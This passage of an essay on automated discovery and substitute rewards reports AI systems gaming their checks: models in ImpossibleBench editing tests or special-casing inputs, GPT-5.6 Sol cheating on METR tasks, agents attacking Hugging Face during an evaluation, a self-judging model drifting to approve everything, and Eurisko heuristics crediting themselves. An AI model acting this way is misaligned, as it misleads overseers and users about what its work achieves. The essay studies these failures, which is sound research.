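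To illustrate the gap, they imagine showing pictures of five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never encountered mathematics. They doubt that any current system would form the concept of number and keep it for later use, though they report no experiment. They do point to DreamCoder, a program that solves small programming tasks and turns recurring fragments of its solutions into functions it can reuse on later tasks. People still choose DreamCoder's tasks and evaluator.

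The verifier gap comes in two forms. With a new drug, the test exists but takes years. Cao and Yang regard this mainly as a problem of working out which early decisions deserve credit for a late result. With a concept such as entropy, the test may not exist yet, because the tasks that would show its value can't be stated until people have the concept. This matters because both of Cao and Yang's conditions require a list of tasks, and a concept's most important uses may not be on it.

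The history of entropy only partly supports this. Clausius was trying to reconcile the known limit on the efficiency of heat engines with the conservation of energy, so his contemporaries could judge his work against that problem. They couldn't have judged entropy's later use in statistical physics, or in the information theory Claude Shannon published in 1948. An existing test can therefore measure some of a new concept's value and leave out most of it. Similarly, AlphaEvolve's evaluator scored the size of a set but not the idea in its construction, which a mathematician noticed.

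Cao and Yang rank systems from L0 to L3. Chat assistants that answer without feedback are at L0, and AlphaEvolve, which improves its attempts against a fixed evaluator, is at L1. DreamCoder and systems that propose and run research projects are at L2, because they extend their vocabulary or search space within limits that people set. L3 systems would revise both their concepts and their standards, and Cao and Yang find no clear example. These placements are judgements, since nobody has measured the systems against the two conditions. L3 would also bring a new danger, because a system that can change its own standards can succeed by lowering them. Cao and Yang warn that such a system might drift from its original objectives or game its own scores.

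### AM and Eurisko

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat presented AM, the Automated Mathematician, a program that seemed to close the vocabulary gap. It started with simple ideas about sets and went on to define numbers and primes. AM represented each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by altering these programs. It relied on many heuristics, or rules of thumb, some for proposing what to try and others for scoring how interesting the results were.

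Its route to numbers shows how a small change to a rule could produce a large idea. Two lists are equal if their first items match and the remaining items form equal lists under the same rule. If the requirement that first items match is removed, the rule accepts any two lists of the same length. A list of five apples then matches a list of five chairs, and the property they share is the number five.

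AM eventually stopped producing good ideas because, according to Lenat and Brown in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Lenat tried to fix this by making heuristics another subject for the program to explore, which led to a successor, Eurisko. But when the program altered heuristics the way AM had altered mathematical concepts, the results were almost always useless, and often worse than useless.

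This failure helped explain the earlier success. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat traced the success to a deep relationship between Lisp and mathematics, which meant that a random change to a short Lisp program often produced another meaningful mathematical idea. Lisp had no such relationship with heuristics. Much of the apparent creativity had therefore come from the language people chose. Lenat built Eurisko a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of parts, so that small changes would usually make sense. With it, Eurisko found some useful designs and heuristics in eight areas, including fleets for a naval war game and three-dimensional computer chips.

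Eurisko could also revise the rules it used to judge its own work, which exposed it to the verifier gap. Some heuristics raised their scores without contributing anything. In the best-known case, a heuristic looked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of their discoverers. Lenat also hoped that Eurisko would improve its own control code, but he reported that its attempts always produced bugs. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) wrote that AM had not fulfilled its promise and that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

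Lenat's programs ran on the computers of their time and knew almost nothing beyond what he had given them, so we can't infer from their limits what a modern language model can do. But they show why a list of impressive concepts is weak evidence that a program extends its own vocabulary. Judging that also requires knowing how often the same changes produce anything useful when the language fits the subject less well.

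### Deutsch's objection

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, doubts that any criterion fixed beforehand could drive the creation of explanations. In his essay *Creative blocks*, he argues that the laws of physics imply that artificial intelligence is possible, but that nobody can specify human creativity the way programmers specify everything else a program does.

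The post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes Deutsch's main example. A programmer can specify a temperature converter by listing the correct output for each input. If someone tried to specify a program that explains dark matter in the same way, by listing acceptable explanations, no explanation it produced from the list would be new, because whoever wrote the list would already have thought of it.

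This argument rules out a list, but not every test. As Newell and Simon replied to Meno, one can recognise a thing without being able to produce it. Physicists could require an explanation of dark matter to predict how fast stars orbit in the outer parts of galaxies and how much galaxy clusters bend light. A program could apply this test to an explanation that nobody had thought of.

Deutsch's better argument is that a formula could pass such a test and explain nothing, because with enough adjustable numbers it can fit all the existing measurements. Deutsch holds that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that its details can't change without spoiling it. A programmer could try to capture this by penalising adjustable numbers, but a successful new theory may also change which observations need explaining and what counts as an explanation. Newton's law of gravitation, for instance, offered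 no mechanism for how one body pulls another, so some of his contemporaries rejected it, and a test based on their standard would have scored it badly.

Deutsch's account of science includes trial and error. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him describing science as seeing a problem, guessing at explanations, then criticising and testing them. This is close to Campbell's variation and selective retention, but in science the criticism can be as original as the guess, so people keep improving the evaluator along with the theories. Deutsch also says that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, whereas the argument from measurable targets starts after someone has made that choice.

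### Decomposition and evolution

Simon's account of design suggests a reply, which is that the whole process may not need a criterion fixed beforehand if each step has its own. Entropy might have been discovered this way. Consider an ideal engine that takes in 1,200 joules of heat at 400 kelvin, turns 300 into work and gives out 900 at 300 kelvin. The amounts of heat entering and leaving differ, but heat divided by temperature is 3 joules per kelvin in both cases. Finding a quantity that enters and leaves such an engine in equal amounts is a problem with a numerical test, and a modest search over formulas would solve it.

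That step is easy to write down today, but in 1850 somebody had to decide that a balanced quantity was worth looking for, and the test doesn't explain that decision. Memory could have helped, since physicists had just learned how useful the conservation of energy was. Simon's method can therefore reach some new concepts if each step reminds the solver of a suitable criterion for the next. How often this happens is an empirical question, and an example reconstructed by someone who already knows the answer can't settle it.

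Evolution is a stronger counterexample to the idea that creation needs a stated target. Natural selection produced wings, photosynthesis and brains through variation and retention, without anyone specifying them. Organisms that left more descendants became more common, but what it took to do so kept changing, because each organism's environment included other organisms that were also evolving. Deutsch can accept this, because he thinks evolution creates knowledge but not explanations, although it did produce brains that explain things.

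People may not be able to get evolution's results on demand. Evolution took billions of years, and Stanley and colleagues reported in 2017 that even the most sophisticated evolutionary programs soon run out of new things to find in their search space. Evolution's products also serve survival and reproduction rather than goals that anyone chose. A researcher who wants to cure a particular disease would have to add a test of whether what the process invents cures that disease.

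## Substitute measures and how they fail

Most of the work people want done has no exact test. No program can calculate whether an essay is persuasive, an app is pleasant to use or a research idea is worth a year's effort. To apply trial and error to such work, people need a substitute measure, a score used in place of a goal they can't measure directly. A good substitute would make premise 4 true by giving the open-ended problem a test. But it puts premise 3 in doubt, because a result can pass the test without serving the goal.

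### Learning a score from people's choices

People are inconsistent when they give marks out of ten, but they can usually say which of two things they prefer. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used such choices to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how much people will like an output. It gives each output a number r, and predicts that a person will prefer A to B with probability

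1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If output A scores 2 and output B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person will choose A is 0.73. Training adjusts the network so that it assigns higher probability to the choices people actually made. An RL program can then use the network's score, r, as its reward in millions of trials, although people have compared only a small number of outputs.

Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person compare videos of its attempts, so nobody had to define a backflip. The roughly 900 comparisons took less than an hour. In another experiment, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. Because people judged it from videos, it learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object.

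OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. This is good evidence that a learned score can improve work that has no exact test, at least in the judgment of the people who use it.

Reward models need a lot of labelled data and extra computation, and they tend to pick up superficial features that happen to go with good answers (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*). For example, if people mostly preferred longer answers because they were more thorough, a reward model may learn to reward length. Several newer methods try to tie the score more closely to what makes an answer good.

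### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric divides one large judgement into several smaller ones. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, used rubrics to train a language model to write small web applications. The rubrics, which combine human knowledge of the field with a model's help, list what each application should do, such as open a panel after a click. A model then reads the application's code and looks for violations. An application with an invalid format or faulty source code earns 0, one that would fail when run earns 0.1, and any other earns

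0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P)

where P is the total penalty for the requirements it violates. An application with penalties of 0.25 therefore earns 0.8. Several imperfect applications will usually get different rewards, so GRPO has something to learn from even when none of them is fully correct.

The model passed 26.85% of the tasks on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of interactive web applications, before RL and 41.25% after. This is a large gain, but comparing the model with its untrained version doesn't show how well RL would have worked with a different reward. The evaluator infers an application's behavior from its source code, so it may miss faults that appear only in a browser.

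Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, tested a similar idea on tasks where they could check the judge. They wanted a model to follow instructions with several requirements, such as a request for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". Their procedure had four steps:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions.
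2. The model in training, Command R7B, wrote several answers to the instruction.
3. Another language model judged each answer on each item of the checklist.
4. The reward was the share of items that the judge approved, and GRPO updated the model.

Before this training, Command R7B scored 73.9% on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts. Training raised its score to 84.2% with a judge of 20 billion parameters and 85.0% with one of 120 billion. IFEval scores responses by fixed rules, such as counting bullet points, so the gain doesn't depend on a model's grading. A model trained with those rules as its reward reached 88.9%, so the larger judge produced about three quarters of the improvement that the rules did.

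The checklist helped partly because the judge was much better at assessing single requirements than whole answers. When the smaller judge gave one verdict on a whole answer, it approved 48% of correct answers and 34% of incorrect ones. When it judged one requirement at a time, it approved 87% of the requirements that were met and 28% of those that weren't.

If one answer meets all three requirements and another meets only two, their expected checklist scores are 0.87 and (0.87 + 0.87 + 0.28) / 3, or about 0.67. The difference is 0.20, and if the judge's errors are independent, the typical random error in each score is also about 0.20. With single verdicts, the expected difference is only 0.14 and the random error is almost 0.50, so training would need many more answers to detect which is better.

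With partial credit, even an accurate judge would give two thirds of the reward to an answer that fails one of three requirements. This matters little if the answer has one bullet point too many, but much more if it gives the wrong dose of a medicine. Dash and colleagues show mathematically that a longer checklist can't make up for too much of this bias. Checklist quality also mattered in practice. After 200 training steps with the smaller judge, the model scored 75.1% with checklists that Command R7B had written itself, 82.4% with DeepSeek-R1's, and 85.9% when the checklists contained the true requirements.

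IFEval's instructions already state what a good answer must do, so the checklist only has to restate it. If the request were for a moving poem, somebody would have to decide what makes a poem moving before a judge could check each item, and a poem could satisfy every item without moving its readers.

### Using answers that already exist

Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by starting from an answer that is already good. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had a language model extract keywords from reference answers and write short programs to check features of style, such as length and formatting. The reward is the average of a content score and a style score. For each key point, the content score is

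(length of the longest sequence of keywords in the same order in both answers) / (number of keywords in the longer list)

Suppose a reference answer about photosynthesis contains the keywords light, water, carbon dioxide and sugar, in that order. An answer that mentions light, carbon dioxide and sugar scores 3/4. But an answer containing only the four keywords in a row would score 1. The style checks might catch this if one of them requires a minimum length.

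On five benchmarks of instruction-following, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward averaged 39.8, compared with 37.3 for one trained with a reward model and 37.2 for one trained with a language model grading its answers against rubrics. Language models judge some of these benchmarks, but their preferences don't fully explain the advantage. On IFEval, which is scored by fixed rules, the model scored 47.8, compared with 43.2 and 43.9 for the other two.

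The method requires a good answer that someone, or in this case another language model, has already written. Deutsch's objection to a list of acceptable explanations applies, because a better answer built on different ideas would contain few of the keywords and score badly. The method is therefore useful for teaching a model to do what others can already do, but poor at rewarding discoveries.

Zhang and colleagues turn open-ended writing tasks into multiple-choice questions with verifiable rewards, instead of scoring new text. Each question gives the model a request and two responses in random order, one that people or models preferred and one that they rejected. The model has to reason about which is better, and it earns 1 for picking the preferred response and 0 otherwise, which a simple program can check. When Zhang and colleagues used only these questions, the model's written answers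 became very short, so they added a small amount of training with an ordinary reward model.

The baseline was the same 14-billion-parameter model trained entirely with a reward model, on the same number of examples. It averaged 37.47 across seven benchmarks, and the new method averaged 40.76. Language models judged the answers on most of these benchmarks. Nearly half of the total gain came from AlpacaEval 2.0, where the score rose from 28.78 to 39.41. On the two benchmarks scored by fixed rules, the gains were only about 1.3 points each. For a model that hadn't previously learned to reason at length, the average gain was 0.50.

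These results suggest that practice at judging writing can make a model better at writing, but they are weak evidence of how much better, since the judges may share the tastes the model learned in training. The multiple-choice test can be scored exactly, but it measures skill at judging, and the goal was skill at writing. Premise 3 concerns whether the first skill carries over to the second.

### When the evaluator changes too

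A fixed judge limits what a model can learn from it. In one of Dash and colleagues' experiments, the judge was Command R7B as it stood before training, and the trained model scored 73.8% on IFEval, no better than before. A natural remedy seems to be letting the judge improve along with the model, for instance by using one network for both.

A network that marks its own work can increase its reward by writing better answers or by becoming a more lenient judge, and the update rule does not favour the first. Dash and colleagues found that, without safeguards, the measured reward rose while the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. They call this "always-yes collapse" because the judge drifts towards approving almost everything.

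The researchers reduced the problem by continuing to train the network's judgement on examples with known verdicts, and by penalising approvals of some items in answers that had failed overall. The IFEval score then rose to 77.0% in a shorter run of 100 steps. The gain was modest and relied on labels from outside the loop.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let evaluators develop in a more controlled way. Their system searches for better AI agents, each made of a language model and the code that directs it. It edits the code but doesn't train the model. Each period of the search works as follows:

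1. One evaluator stays fixed and scores all the candidate agents.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators and tests them on examples with known verdicts, such as papers that reviewers accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the old evaluator only if it does better on these examples.
4. The system deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator, so it never compares marks given by different standards.

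On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the search developed a code reviewer alongside the programming agent. Its best agent passed the benchmark's own tests on 82.1% of tasks it hadn't seen, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from the same kind of search with fixed evaluators and 68.8% for the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, at the same level of effort. This is good evidence that a learned evaluator can help, but the reviewer only supplemented the exact tests that the search also used.

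There was no exact test for scientific papers. At similar search cost, the share of papers that a panel of reviewers accepted rose from 21.8% with the baseline's writer to 38.8% with the new one, and a longer search reached 40.5%. All four reviewers were AI systems, and the search itself had produced one of them. One reviewer accepted 5% of the best writer's papers, while another accepted 86%. Every reviewer preferred the new writer to the baseline's, so the papers probably improved by some standard the reviewers share, but no human reviewed them.

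The results for Olympiad proofs are weaker. The system's best proof-writer averaged 4.33 marks out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a program that people designed for the purpose. When Iacob and colleagues left out the grader that their search developed, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08, respectively.

The best reviewer from the baseline search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. To correct this, the new system rewarded later reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. This produced a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates. But the reward treats every such earlier acceptance as a mistake, and nobody had checked whether some of those papers deserved to be accepted.

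This system changes its evaluators but always compares them on the same examples. The search is therefore still subject to what Cao and Yang call the verifier gap, because past verdicts may be a poor guide to judging work that needs a new standard.

### Rewards from the world

David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a different remedy in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). They object to rewarding an agent for what a person thinks of its plan before anyone has tried it, because such a reward can't teach the agent to find a plan whose value the person fails to see. They would instead base rewards on measured effects, such as a student's exam results, the strength of a new material or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. People could still give feedback, but they would report what happened to them, since a person learns more about a cake by eating it than by reading the recipe.

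They expect such agents to keep adapting for months or years, using world models, which are internal simulations that predict the consequences of the agents' actions, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reports that they also predict experience will become the main source of improvement and far exceed the amount of human data used in today's systems.

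Measured effects solve one problem with human judgement, but they are often substitutes themselves. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent meant to improve a user's fitness could be rewarded according to heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Such an agent could raise the number of steps by urging a user with an injured knee to keep walking. Silver and Sutton propose letting the user's feedback adjust how the reward combines the measurements, so that a small amount of feedback could correct a large amount of automatic learning. That would help if the user notices the harm and connects it with the advice, but the final evaluation would again depend on the user's judgement.

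Slow feedback is another obstacle. Exam results may take a year, so an agent can't test a million ways of teaching Spanish the way AlphaZero played millions of games. A world model could supply faster trials, but they would be useful only as far as the model was accurate. Sutton's own views also count against relying on simulation for long. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, he and Khurram Javed defend a "big world hypothesis", the view that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so every approximation needs constant updating.

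The paper's strongest example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more. But Lean checks each proof exactly and immediately, so AlphaProof's success is little evidence of how well rewards from the physical world would work.

Silver left DeepMind and started a company in London, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, describe the plan to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pre-training. Without human examples to imitate, the system may succeed very rarely at first. All its attempts at a real-world task can fail, whereas self-play in Go always produces a winner.

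The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, at a valuation of about $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). Three of the new "cofounders" had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will use Google's data centres and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) noted in April that the company had no established commercial product, and it appears to have published no technical results since. The investment is evidence of confidence in Silver, whose record is excellent, but not yet evidence that the method works outside games and formal proof.

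### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when a government uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the 1970s Donald Campbell, who had described discovery as blind variation and selective retention, gave a similar warning about school tests.

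Suppose readers value an answer with x supporting details at 10x − x². A few details help, but too many bury the point. Someone trains a reward model on answers with 0 to 3 details, and it learns the simple rule 7x, which puts all of those answers in the right order. RL then looks for the answers with the highest score:

| Details | Score from the reward model | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 |
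| 3 | 21 | 21 |
| 5 | 35 | 25 |
| 8 | 56 | 16 |
| 10 | 70 | 0 |

As answers gain more details, the score keeps rising, but their value peaks at five details and then falls to zero. The reward model was accurate about every kind of answer in its training data, but optimisation produced other kinds, which it scored wrongly. More training examples of the same kinds wouldn't have revealed the problem.

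Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model to score well on the smaller models. The language model's gold score rose at first and then fell, while its score from the smaller model kept rising.

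They got one of their curves by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. They measured optimisation by a distance d from the original model, which for this method is

d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed the curve

d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α / 2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, choosing the best of 16 answers gives a gold score of 0.99, the best of 1,400 gives 1.25, and the best of 100,000 gives 1.14. For RL, they found a similar curve with the logarithm of d in the brackets. Larger reward models and more training data allowed more improvement before the fall.

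The gold standard was itself a model, so the exact curves may not hold for human judgement. But the general shape shows why a poor measure can still produce good results. *SARL*, a method from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), rewards the pattern of a model's reasoning and never checks its answer. It sorts the steps into kinds, such as planning and calculation, and draws a map with a line between any two kinds that follow one another. The reward is

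C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

where C measures how often the neighbours of one kind of step are also neighbours of each other, and L is the average number of lines between two kinds. Four kinds of step in a simple chain have a C of 0 and an L of 1.67, so they earn 0.375. Three kinds of step repeated in a cycle have a C of 1 and an L of 1, and so earn the maximum of 1, whatever the steps say.

A model could get the maximum reward by rotating among three kinds of nonsense. Yet training with this reward raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 64.5 to 72.2, slightly above the 71.7 it reached when rewarded for correct answers. Wang and colleagues also report that the trained model stayed unusually close to the original. This fits the early part of Gao's curve, where a measure that only correlates with quality is enough to improve it. The same reward may not work under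 much heavier optimisation.

A score becomes misleading only when the search can reach results for which the score and the goal differ. Goodhart's law is therefore too strong if it means that every target must fail. Go programs have optimised for winning for years, and that target has not failed, because winning is the goal of Go. But stronger systems can reach more results, so a test that was adequate for one system may fail for its successor.

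### Cheating on coding tests

Reward hacking means raising a score in a way that doesn't serve the goal the score stands for, which makes it different from the goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun. Programming is a good place to measure reward hacking because a test suite gives a precise score and people can read the code to see how a model passed.

"ImpossibleBench" (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, measures how often models cheat on coding tests. It takes tasks from two existing coding benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds two numbers while a test requires 2 + 3 to equal 6. No program that follows the instructions can pass, so a model's pass rate is its cheating rate. The models sometimes edited the tests, wrote special cases for the inputs in them, or changed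 what it means for two values to be equal. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark.

GPT-5's 76% cheating rate comes from tasks where the tests conflict with the instructions, so it doesn't measure how often the model cheats on ordinary tasks, where it can earn the same score honestly. GPT-5 is also no longer a recent model, but the study shows that a capable model will often treat passing the tests as the goal even when that means violating the instructions.

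Newer models still cheat enough to make their abilities hard to measure. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider these figures robust. The model's behaviour was the same in both cases, so the more than twentyfold difference comes from how cheating was scored.

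The behaviour can also have effects outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an evaluation attacked the company Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

### Better tests and clearer instructions

Fairly simple changes can prevent much of this cheating. In one part of ImpossibleBench, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from about 90% to about 1% when it was strictly instructed to follow the description and stop if the tests contradicted it. The instruction helped much less on longer tasks with larger codebases. When Zhong and colleagues gave the model a way to report a faulty task to a person, its cheating rate on some of those tasks fell from 54% to 9%. This suggests that the model sometimes cheated because it had no acceptable way to give up.

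Better evaluators also help. Correcting the score helped in AlphaEvolve's triangle problem, and adding safeguards helped with Dash and colleagues' model that marked its own work. Farahbakhsh and colleagues kept the evaluator out of the agent's reach, which rules out the crudest kind of cheating. These results are strong evidence against the view that trial and error inevitably corrupts any score.

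However, people could correct these faults because they had another measure of success. A proof had already settled the triangle problem, Dash and colleagues could check the judge's verdicts against fixed rules, and the tasks in ImpossibleBench are impossible by design. Without such a measure, a developer sees only that the score has risen. Human reviewers can provide one, for instance by reading code that has passed its tests, as long as they can recognise the faults.

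Protecting a test can also make it less useful. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from the models almost eliminated cheating but made the models worse at ordinary tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. A compromise was to let the models read the tests but not edit them, though they could still write code for the particular cases the tests contained.

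## How current systems do on work without a complete test

A system may score well on a task only because it has practised a great deal, so the score can be a poor guide to how it will handle unfamiliar work. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, meaning the ability to perform a task well, over a range of tasks. His definition takes into account what the system already knew, how much experience it had, and how unfamiliar the tasks are. AlphaGo Zero became extremely skilful at Go, but only after playing far more games than a person could in a lifetime.

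Attempts are often scarce outside games and software. When they are scarce, premise 2 of the argument from measurable targets depends on how much a system learns from each attempt.

### Games with hidden aims

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built a test of this kind of learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of simple video games that the designers tried to make unlike any existing game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. An AI agent is told to win, but not what counts as winning or what the keys do, so it has to find out by experimenting.

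Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means only that some people can solve each one. The designers also wanted to prevent wins by blind trial and error, so a player who presses keys at random should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except on the easy opening levels.

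The score for each completed level is

(actions a typical successful person needed / actions the agent needed)²

up to a limit slightly above 1. An uncompleted level scores 0, and later levels count for more. An agent that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as people do scores 25%, so a low score can come from slow learning as well as from failure.

In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (after rescoring in April). Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July, according to The Decoder. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

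The foundation also tested Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, where it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. On the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning setting turned off.

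TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The headline goes too far if it means that the model made no difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% in July with the same two features. OpenAI ran that test itself, so the comparison is rough, but the better harness evidently doesn't account for all of Astra's improvement. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, who remember what they have tried without having to write it down.

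On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to stay more efficient than AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games. Astra's result is strong evidence that a current system can learn a new task of this kind from very few attempts.

It is weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because his definition also takes into account a system's experience before the test. The ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that some models had practised on large numbers of puzzles like those in the foundation's two earlier benchmarks. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the number code for colours from those puzzles, although its instructions never mentioned the code. The new test games are private and differ from the public examples, so a model can't memorise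 them beforehand. But a developer could still generate many similar games for practice, and the count of actions during the test would not reveal this.

Human preparation can also raise a score without making the model a better learner. Researchers who had seen a few of the public games built harnesses for them. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

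Each game has one fixed goal, and the program that runs the game detects when a player has achieved it. The paper lists goal-setting among the abilities that the games test, but an agent only has to work out which goal the designer set, whereas a scientist choosing a research question has to set one. ARC Prize accepts that the games have closed-ended rules and goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also criticises Chollet's definition for ignoring whether a system sets its own goals, and argues that a benchmark built on it may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

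The ARC-AGI-3 paper also proposes two conditions under which today's reasoning models can automate work. The underlying model must know enough about the field, and the field must give exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Astra's result counts against a strict reading of the first condition, because each game is new and needs almost no prior knowledge. It doesn't count against the second, because the games give exact feedback by ending a level as soon as the player wins it.

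### What reviewers and clients accept

In software, people can review code that has passed a test and see what the test leaves out. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. METR scored the agent's code with tests written by the projects' developers, which the agent couldn't see, and the code passed 38% of the time.

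METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to be added to the project's code. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do its main job properly. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken.

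The sample was tiny, and the reviewers didn't work on the projects. METR (2026) improved on both points. Four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that AI models had written to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. They came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and the maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each one.

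Maintainers don't always agree with earlier decisions, so METR also gave them 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted. They approved only 68%. METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to correct for this, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even with this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. On average, the models' approval rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores. Some of the rejected patches were only badly written, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the problem.

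Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The study does show that premise 3 often fails for an ordinary test suite, although existing concepts are enough to describe what is missing. A program can check formatting, and a rubric can list the documentation a project expects. In its earlier study, METR treated how well language models can judge such requirements as an open question. Dash and colleagues' checklists suggest that language models can be useful judges when the requirements are stated.

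The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of paid work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released it in October 2025. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at the time, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

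This measure counts a nearly correct project as a failure. Many projects also require software for handling drawings, sound or video, so the result reflects weak tools as well as poor judgement about what a client wants. The result is a year old, and models have improved so much since then that it can serve as a baseline for later results but not as an estimate of what current agents could earn.

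### Unpublished research questions

A checklist is harder to write for research, because much of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data.

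The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, further credits for experiments, and access to the web. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The paper on personas scored 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the paper on tables scored 1, a strong rejection.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve. The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

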